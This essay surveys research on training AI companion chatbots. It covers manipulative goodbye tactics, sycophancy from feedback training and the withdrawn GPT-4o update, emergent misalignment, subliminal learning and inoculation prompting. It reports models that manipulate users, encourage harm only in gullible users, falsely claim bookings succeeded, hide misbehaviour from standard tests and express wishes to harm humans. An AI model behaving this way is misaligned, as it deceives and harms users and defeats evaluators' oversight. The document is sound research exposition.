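Commercial companions sometimes behave as we would expect if they were trained to get any reply at all. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* reports on a working paper by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, who studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In more than 37% of these conversations, the chatbot used at least one manipulative tactic, such as implying that it would suffer if the user left. Five of the six apps did this, and users sometimes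 engaged up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye as they otherwise did.

The researchers did not establish why the chatbots act clingy. Possible causes include engagement rewards, training on fiction in which lovers often beg each other to stay, and character descriptions that specify a clingy partner.

### Training against simulated users

Best-of-N can only choose among replies the chatbot already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can move a model further from its original behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might change a model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had safety training, and had other language models play the users and give the feedback. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the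 best- and worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

In one setting, which resembled therapy, simulated users described a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting it. In another, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and they tended to give bad feedback if the chatbot told them so. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged the harmful wishes and lied that bookings had gone through. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights also became much more harmful.

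Unsurprisingly, a model learns to encourage drug use if every user rewards it for doing so. In a more interesting experiment, only 2% of the therapy users did. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage harm in the 2% and behave properly with everyone else. According to the paper, this also happened when the descriptions did not call the users gullible.

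In the earlier example of warm and dry openings, training on one subject changed the others too, because they shared a number. In the therapy experiment, becoming more encouraging with every user would lower the model's reward with 98% of them. The model scores best by giving the harmful reply only in response to whatever distinguishes the remaining 2%.

Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. An owner gives feedback on her own conversation, and the context may contain a lot of information about her.

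To reduce the harm, the team tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but this had little effect. It also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before the model trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem, and in the 2% experiment the trained model scored no differently from the original.

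It is uncertain how far this carries over to a real app, since no real users took part. The simulated users gave feedback far more consistently than people do, and a real developer would have ratings for only a small share of messages, something like the 1% at Chai. Williams and colleagues concede that their feedback is not representative, but argue that it only needs to be realistic for a small minority of users. That seems fair for the therapy setting, because some people do reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear. The argument is less convincing for a setting the paper itself calls unrealistic, in which users decide whether to try something harmful and then enjoy it.

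### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A few months later, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI had changed the reward signals used to train it. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback.

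OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weight given to each signal can make training favour flattery, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.5 below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.8 above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.24 lower overall. If the two signals have equal weight, it scores 0.15 higher.

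OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users. A trial based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is poorly suited to catching a fault caused by training on those ratings.

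The episode is still weak evidence about the thumbs data alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part", and it has not published a version with only the thumbs signal removed.

### Whether people's preferences cause sycophancy

Many researchers thought the GPT-4o case confirmed an older explanation, that models flatter people because people reward flattery. The main evidence for it came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in five assistants of the time. In one model, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

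"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether preference data encouraged sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those features about as well as a preference model with 52 billion weights. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors that a reply would be chosen.

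However, no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also helped. How much a 6-point difference matters depends on the training that follows. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, and with β at 0.1, the formula above turns an even split between two replies into 92% for the higher-scoring one. In practice, other features also affect the result. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell. But the answers were less truthful than those they got when they added a user's request for the truth to the preference model's prompt.

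Two papers from late 2026 dispute how much people's preferences are to blame for sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that agreement is often right. If a user says that her husband should not have emptied their joint account, a reply that agrees with her is not sycophantic. They had a language model grade how agreeable each reply in three preference datasets was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

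In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies from competing models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three datasets. The gaps were often largest when the user was right, as with valid factual claims (14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena). Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that feedback teaches models to flatter.

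The study's breakdown is less reassuring for companions than that conclusion. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, the largest gap in the main results. The gap was 3.4 points for HH-RLHF and −2.3 for Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Chatbot Arena's voters are the closest of the three groups to people rating their own conversations, and companion users often talk about relationships. The study examined the ratings but did not train a model on them.

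In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the same models after each stage of training. This is possible only when a developer publishes the intermediate versions, so they used three small open models: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Separate tests measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, its agreement with the user's opinions, and social sycophancy, such as excessive validation in reply to requests for advice.

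| Test | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
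| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the rest. Social sycophancy, probably the most relevant of the three kinds for a companion, rose by 27 to 35 points between pretraining and the end of supervised fine-tuning. All three models gave way under pushback less often after fine-tuning than after pretraining, but in SmolLM3 the drop came from an extra stage between the two, and fine-tuning then raised the rate from 24.5% to 53.4%. Sycophancy therefore seems to be several habits with different origins. OLMo 3 also became much more agreeable about opinions in a last training stage that used automatically checkable rewards, which fits neither explanation well.

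To look for the source of the sycophancy in the training data, the team then found a direction in each model's internal activity that goes with sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly samples of training text activated it. Fine-tuning data scored about as high as preference data, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from supervised fine-tuning, and datasets about personas, which often describe named people in cheerful language, tended to score high. A high score suggests that the data influenced the model's behaviour but doesn't prove it.

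Yang and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument. Much of the fine-tuning data was written by larger commercial models that had already undergone preference training. If people's ratings made those models sycophantic, the small models could have learned this by imitating them, and it would look like an effect of fine-tuning. As a preliminary check, the team scored one dataset of human preferences, which came out lower than both kinds of training data, but this can't show whether ratings made the commercial models sycophantic.

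The study is consistent with OpenAI's account, because a model can acquire most of its sycophancy from example conversations and still become noticeably more sycophantic when its developer adds a new reward signal. The results for the three open models reflect particular published recipes for preference training, none of which used votes from a live companion app.

### When another model does the grading

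Human ratings are slow and expensive, so some developers have a language model grade replies against written criteria. This makes the owner's taste matter less and the wording of the criteria matter more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effects of criteria that describe qualities a companion developer might well want.

Researchers began with 3,602 values that models express in real conversations and picked 20 that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote the grading criteria. Although nobody had mentioned sycophancy to the model, some of its criteria rewarded something very close. Those for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

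For each value the team trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a grader that emphasised it and another with a grader that favoured its opposite. The method, GRPO, has the model write several replies to the same prompt and compares their grades:

$$\text{push on reply } i = \frac{r_i - \text{average grade}}{\text{spread of grades}}$$

Dividing by the spread of the grades can make small differences count as much as large ones. If three replies get 7 out of 10 and a slightly more supportive one gets 7.2, the fourth is reinforced as strongly as if the grades were 4, 4, 4 and 6. A grader that only slightly favours agreement can therefore have a steady effect over many rounds of training.

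After 1,000 training steps, the models whose graders emphasised the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for those whose graders used the opposite criteria. With a neutral grader, the rate was 37.89%. The rate was higher with the emphasising graders than with the opposite criteria for all 20 values, and this gap grew throughout training, from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at the end. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

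The effect is modest, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues made it easier to find by choosing values that were likely to produce sycophancy. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions. The study also used only one small model and one training method. They present the result as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how common it is in deployed systems. A developer could still arrive at the pattern in the warmth experiment through this mechanism, without collecting any human ratings.

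### Where the two sides agree

The dispute is narrower than the title *Don't Blame The Preferences* suggests. Yang and colleagues also found that preferred replies activate the sycophancy direction more than rejected ones, on average, in the data for all three of their models. Sharma and colleagues and the Meta team used other methods and found the same tendency to favour agreement. Nobody in the debate claims that people always prefer flattery, and Sharma and colleagues reported that people tend to prefer truthful replies.

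Researchers still disagree about how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from that lean. The share probably varies with who does the rating and what they are talking about, as the contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests.

The proposed remedies are compatible too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative raters, and reweighting the data so it does not reward agreement where correction is needed. Yang and colleagues want developers to start earlier, with the text for pretraining and the examples for fine-tuning. A companion developer could also help settle the question for its own product by training one model with its users' votes and one without, then publishing the comparison, but no companion company appears to have done so.

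## When training on one subject changes behaviour in others

The warm models in the *Nature* study made more mistakes about medicine, although nobody had trained them on false medical claims. This is a mild example of a **side effect**, a change in behaviour outside the subject of the training data. Since 2025, researchers have produced much stranger examples, including models that became hostile after training on faulty code. None of these experiments used romantic conversations, but some used data that a companion company might also use, such as small talk about favourite music.

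### Insecure code and hostile answers

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code that users had not asked for. The models then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes wrote that they wanted to harm humans or take over the world. The group named this **emergent misalignment**.

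Any fine-tuning can disrupt a model's behaviour, so the group also trained models on secure code as a control, and their behaviour did not become hostile. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the comparison on four large models with the same two datasets. They asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100, with higher grades for answers better aligned with human values.

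| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every score by at least 25 points. Fine-tuning on secure code left the two GPT models' scores about the same but lowered Qwen3's by 11 points, so roughly a third of Qwen3's decline with insecure code may come from fine-tuning in general.

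Most answers from such models are still ordinary. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested three other misaligned models, two of which they had trained, and asked each one 24 open-ended questions 50 times. Between 6% and 12.6% of the answers were coherent and clearly misaligned, compared with none before the training. At 6%, a developer who reads ten answers has a 54% chance of seeing none of these.

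Training on subjects other than code can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice in several subjects, but not after fine-tuning on good advice in the same subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice also caused broad misalignment.

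Even harmless training data can change how a model behaves on other subjects. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions about art, music and literature, with answers that expressed very unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. Of all these datasets, this one looks most like companion chat, because owners ask their companions what they like, and a developer might well give a character odd tastes to make it memorable.

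It also seems to matter whether a person or a model wrote the text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but model-written question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. The format changed along with the writer, so either could explain the difference. Similarly, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that natural human text caused broad misalignment only if the starting model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model became slightly incoherent. A companion developer that trains on synthetic conversations instead of its users' real ones may therefore protect privacy but make side effects more likely.

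### Old bird names and a borrowed biography

In December 2025 the same group published a result it called **weird generalisation**. The group had trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. For instance, it said that the United States has 38 states, which was last true in 1889.

In a related experiment, a model was trained on harmless biographical facts that together fitted one person. The model then answered as that person.

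Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar effect without any training. They put up to 32 first-person questions and answers about an unnamed historical figure's life into the context of Llama 3.3 70B, then asked the model for its name, birthplace, era and occupation. The more facts the context contained, the more often the model answered as the figure.

Companion developers routinely work with biographies, and these can add details that the developer didn't specify. The self-written biographies in Open Character Training, for example, went beyond the original list of traits. A reviewer might approve each detail separately, but if enough of them fit a recognisable kind of person, the model could pick up the other traits of that kind of person, including ones the developer would have rejected. This is an extrapolation from the bird-name and biography results, and no study seems to have tested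 it on a companion.

An owner's life story is probably a smaller risk. Developers usually calculate the training loss only on the companion's replies, so the model does not learn to say facts that appear only in the user's messages. It can still learn to say a fact if the companion repeats it in a reply.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

**Subliminal learning**, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, can change a model's behaviour without any relevant content in the training data. In their main experiment, a "teacher" model instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the same model, fine-tuned on those numbers, then preferred owls too.

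A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how training on numbers can change how often a model names owls. Suppose its tendency to write high numbers (its number score) is *a* + *b*, and its tendency to name owls (its owl score) is *b*. Raising *b* by 1 produces a teacher that names owls more often and has a number score 1 higher. The student starts from the original weights and trains only on the teacher's numbers. Both weights contribute equally to the number score, so training raises each by 0.5. The student's number score now matches the teacher's, and its owl score has also risen by 0.5.

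A student with different wiring might compute the number score as *a* − *b*. Training it to match the same numbers raises *a* by 0.5 and lowers *b* by 0.5, so this student names owls less often than before.

The general version needs a little algebra. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, *J* the table of how strongly each output on the training text responds to each weight, and η the size of a small training step. A student with the same starting weights moves by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, and the overlap between its movement and the teacher's is

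$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta \, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves against the change that produced the teacher. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its *J* is different.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked at what changes inside a student model. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher model's internal activity in a consistent direction, called a steering vector. Students trained on 10,000 samples of the teacher's numbers developed a shift in nearly the same direction, while control students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher did not. Undoing the shift removed more than half of the acquired preference.

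This also explains some of the failures. Blank and colleagues tried sixteen animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the steering vector directly to Qwen2.5-7B nor training it on the teacher's numbers made the model favour the animal.

Transfer also tends to fail when teacher and student come from different base models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions. Training on those answers made a student built on the same model better at counting letters. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

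But the barrier is not absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the properties that teacher and student shared, one at a time, mostly in models with only 160 million weights. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| What teacher and student had in common | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in points |
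|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the pretraining text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models therefore occurs, but it was usually tiny here. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of a student model's weights. Blank and colleagues had found it only with low-rank training, which uses less computing power because it adds a small set of new weights and trains only those.

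According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had, so a developer who checks only for the teacher's trait may miss it. It is also unclear how much of a "preference" students acquire. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that because the teacher always likes the thing in question, the usual experiments can't distinguish a student that has learned to favour owls from one that has only become more likely to mention them.

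For companions, it matters in practice who writes the training text. Published research often uses a larger model to write it. Sturgeon and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write the replies used to train Llama to play historical figures, and larger commercial models wrote much of the fine-tuning data for the three open models in the sycophancy study by Yang and colleagues. Small companion developers probably do the same, but they disclose too little to confirm it.

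If a developer fine-tunes an open model on replies from a commercial one, hidden transfer should be weak because the two models have different bases. The fine-tuned model will still copy whatever manner the replies openly display. Hidden transfer is more likely when a company uses its current companion to write training text for a successor built on the same base model.

### Training on role-play

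Nobody appears to have published a test for these side effects in a model trained on romantic dialogue. In the closest experiment, Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to play ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of past eras.

The researchers tested whether a model that plays Darwin only says what Darwin would have said or also begins to treat his mistaken beliefs as true. They used a truth probe, a simple statistical model that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also had the model assert a false belief, challenged it, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

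| Training | Rise in the probe's score for false beliefs | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character examples | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Training on the 300 examples made the model answer questions about its identity in character 98.4% of the time but hardly changed what it treated as true. Open Character Training changed behaviour much more. The comparison with emergent misalignment is rough because the role-play scores concern outdated science and similar beliefs, while the figure of 0.28 comes from claims such as denials of historical atrocities.

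By analogy, a companion trained on ordinary in-character dialogue might claim a childhood in Lisbon without any wider effect on its grasp of facts. But the comparison with Darwin may not hold for a romantic character, which is supposed to agree, comfort and flatter. Those habits carry over to other subjects more easily than a belief about the ether.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether habits of this sort spread from one subject to another. They had a model answer users' questions about health, careers or car maintenance as an evil, sycophantic or fabricating character. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the answers from one subject and tested the fine-tuned models on the others. All three traits carried over. Sycophancy and fabrication scored much higher than evil, which fits the earlier finding by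 Mukherjee and colleagues that flattery on legal questions spread to finance and sport.

Su and colleagues also report that training on the evil character produced far more misalignment than training on incorrect advice, which produced almost none. This conflicts with the GPT-4o results, but their models were much smaller than GPT-4o, and they counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Bad advice alone may not meet that standard. The evil models kept their scores on a general knowledge test, so a companion could acquire a bad character and still pass tests of ability.

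### Rival explanations

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, proposes that a pretrained model can play many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. In this account, each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character would reply that way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful character starts with a probability of 99% and a malicious one with 1%. The careful character gives dangerous advice 5% of the time, and the malicious one 80%. By Bayes' rule, one piece of dangerous advice in the training data raises the malicious character's probability to 14%, and a second raises it to 72%. The malicious character's other habits become more likely too. Training on the bird names works the same way, because most people who used them lived in the 19th century.

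Interpretability research gives this account some support. Marks and colleagues cite a feature found inside GPT-4o that is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Researchers raised or lowered emergent misalignment by turning this feature up or down. Vetter and colleagues adjusted single features in four open models, which produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned ones back to nearly normal. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

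Costa and Vicente accept that fine-tuning can select a darker character, but think it can also damage a model's general ability to play characters. They call this damage **persona-model collapse**. To test for it, they gave each model 100 personas and had it answer 30 items from a moral questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times per persona. Across all personas and questions, GPT-4o gave an extreme answer (0 or 5) 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code.

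By the team's measure, the models' repeated answers also became less consistent, by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. Most of that instability therefore seems to come from fine-tuning itself. Large swings, however, were much more common after insecure code. GPT-4o's ten answers then spanned at least four points for 109 of 3,000 combinations of persona and question, compared with 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning. There was no detectable loss of general knowledge.

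Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary learning that spreads further to prompts resembling the training data. They object to explaining it in terms of evil characters. For 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, they measured how far each prompt's representation inside the original model was from the average of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 grade its answers for harmfulness. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

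Li and colleagues calculated this figure from averages of up to 20 prompts, using the layer of the model that gave the best result. Predictions for a single prompt would probably be less accurate.

Their experiment on format is harder to explain by character alone. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They also compared the fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to be evil. In the instructed models, distance and harm had no consistent link, and correlations ranged from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another.

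So fine-tuning does not simply bring out the same villainous persona that an instruction would. This is weaker evidence against Marks and colleagues, whose account concerns the assistant's default character, because a changed default could still appear most in familiar kinds of conversation. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) combines the two ideas by linking how widely the effects of training under one set of instructions spread to how close the persona those instructions evoke is to the default persona inside the model. In its experiments, an earlier round of fine-tuning without instructions brought the two personas closer together, and the effects of later training then spread more widely. Developers often fine-tune in stages, so the order of the stages could matter.

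An experiment on a companion could help separate these accounts. Suppose a developer trained a model on dialogue in which a jealous partner manipulates the user. If persona selection is the main cause, the model should also become manipulative about money and work, because a manipulative person would be. Li and colleagues' account predicts that the harm will decrease as conversations become less like the training dialogue, and that rewriting the same manipulation in another format will reduce the harm. Only persona-model collapse predicts that unrelated characters on the same model, such as a patient language tutor, will become cruder and less consistent. That would be a serious problem on a platform where one model plays millions of characters.

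### Inoculation prompting and data filtering

If examples do harm through what they imply about the speaker, a developer can try to change the implication and keep the examples. Two papers called *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Tan and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), proposed the same method at the same time. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for the unwanted behaviour, trains on the same replies, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

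In the two-character example, an instruction to give dangerous advice might make both characters give it 80% of the time. The advice would then be no evidence of which character is speaking, so the probability that it is the malicious one would stay at 1%.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 to use both Spanish and capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

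The researchers then took three datasets that cause emergent misalignment (insecure code, cheating on tests and unusual tastes) and added one line describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant. The misalignment almost disappeared in all three cases, but the models kept the narrow behaviour they were trained on. The meaning of the added line matters, because for insecure code, a similar-looking instruction that did not mention the flaw in the code had no such benefit.

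Wichers and colleagues tested a case much closer to companions. They trained the small model Gemma 2B on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed an answer and the model praised the user and agreed. The user was always right in the training data, but the trained model also agreed with wrong answers. Most instructions telling the model during training that the user was correct reduced this sycophancy, including on other tasks. Instructions to praise the user or gush reduced the amount of praise but mostly did not reduce the sycophancy. This suggests that a companion developer who tried to prevent flattery by asking for it during training would get a model that gushes less but still agrees too much.

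Small changes to an inoculation instruction's wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". The team suggests choosing instructions by how strongly they bring out the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of the five cases it examined, the correlation between this strength and the eventual benefit was between 0.57 and 0.90. In another of its experiments, which used abusive but persuasive Reddit replies, four of five inoculation instructions made the finished model less abusive than simply telling it to behave well when it was used.

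Adding inoculation instructions to clean data did not significantly harm performance on the tasks themselves, but it made the model trained on Reddit replies worse at following instructions. Both groups tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear from their papers how well the method would work with ratings. Tan and colleagues report only early signs that inoculation helps against subliminal learning.

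Filtering the training data seems the more obvious remedy, but direct measurements of how well it prevents emergent misalignment are hard to find. The best reason to expect it to help is that, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the amount of misalignment depended on the share of bad examples. However, some side effects persist after filtering, because a filter can only remove the problems it detects.

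Changing a model's pretraining data does not seem to be enough to stop later training on one subject from affecting its behaviour in others. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, including one trained on filtered data and another on data with extra accounts of well-behaved AI. The extra accounts improved the model's behaviour at first, but fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice misaligned all four models.

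The most promising treatment for subliminal learning is more selective. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes earlier work which found that most of the signal is in a small number of tokens, where teacher models with different traits would write different things. Excluding those tokens from the training loss removed most of the transfer.

A developer can also try to repair a model afterwards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But a repair based on one model's internals may make another model worse. Li and colleagues studied a model trained on bad medical advice that gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own internal direction associated with misalignment lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a model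 trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

The 200 examples may also have been less effective than they seemed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three remedies: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and inoculation. With each, models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when something in the context resembled the original training. Tan and colleagues had seen something similar when an instruction about writing code brought the misalignment back in an inoculated model.

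Companions are especially vulnerable to this problem because they are used in such varied contexts. A developer may test a model with its standard instructions, while owners use it with thousands of character descriptions that nobody at the company has read. If a remedy merely limits the bad behaviour to certain contexts, the developer will find it only by testing with descriptions like those owners write.

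## How character descriptions and long conversations steer a companion

An owner can change her companion's manner in a minute by editing its character description. The model tends to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a character who has spoken curtly for a page will probably stay curt. After fine-tuning, it also tends to follow instructions at the start of the context.

Suppose two characters run on the same model. The first description reads "Nora, a retired nurse. Patient, plain-spoken, asks one question at a time." The second reads "Viktor, a mafia boss. Possessive, jealous, has wanted you for years." The owner tells both, "I'm getting divorced." Nora might answer "I'm sorry. Is anyone with you tonight?" and Viktor might answer "Good. He never deserved you."

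To put a number on the difference, suppose these are the only two possible replies. With Nora's description in the context, the model gives the sympathetic reply a probability of 95%, and with Viktor's 20% (the figures are invented). Researchers usually compare such probabilities as log odds:

$$z = \ln \frac{p(\text{sympathetic reply})}{p(\text{gloating reply})}$$

This gives 2.94 for Nora and −1.39 for Viktor, so swapping the descriptions changes the log odds by 4.33 without changing the weights.

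Neither description mentions divorce. Viktor's contempt for the husband comes from what the model learned about mafia bosses in fiction, so a short description brings in much that its writer never specified.

Other text in the context works the same way. The greeting, which is the character's first message, introduces the character and gives an example of how it talks. If the greeting describes actions between asterisks, later replies will probably do so too. Sample dialogue and the owner's messages give the model more text to continue from.

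On Character.AI, the greeting is often the main text steering a character's behaviour. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, found that only 33% of the characters they collected showed a long description, which can run to 500 characters of text. Only 4% showed a definition, which can run to 32,000.

### What creators write

Between July 2024 and January 2025, Lee and Joseph collected 2.1 million English greetings written by about a million users. By their most cautious estimate, a quarter of the characters came from an existing fandom, such as one for an anime series, a video game or a K-pop group.

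They also used software to sort the greetings by theme. Popular themes included secret crushes at school, mafia romance and arranged marriage. Some characters offered to act as a therapist, and in one group of greetings somebody catches the user self-harming and comforts them. Human annotators agreed with the software's choice of theme 69% of the time, so its counts are only a rough guide.

The greetings tend to give the user a weaker role than the other characters. When two annotators judged 300 greetings each, they rated the user as less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of cases and more powerful in 16.8%. They rated the user as more feminine in 33.3% and less feminine in 9.7%. Typical greetings cast the user as a new student or someone alone, and the other characters as bullies or as rude or cold people.

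Kieserman and colleagues read fewer characters but looked at everything their creators had written. They compared the most popular characters with a random sample.

| What the creator's text set up | Most popular (1,468) | Random sample (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Unhealthy attachment, such as jealousy or obsession | 18% | 9% |
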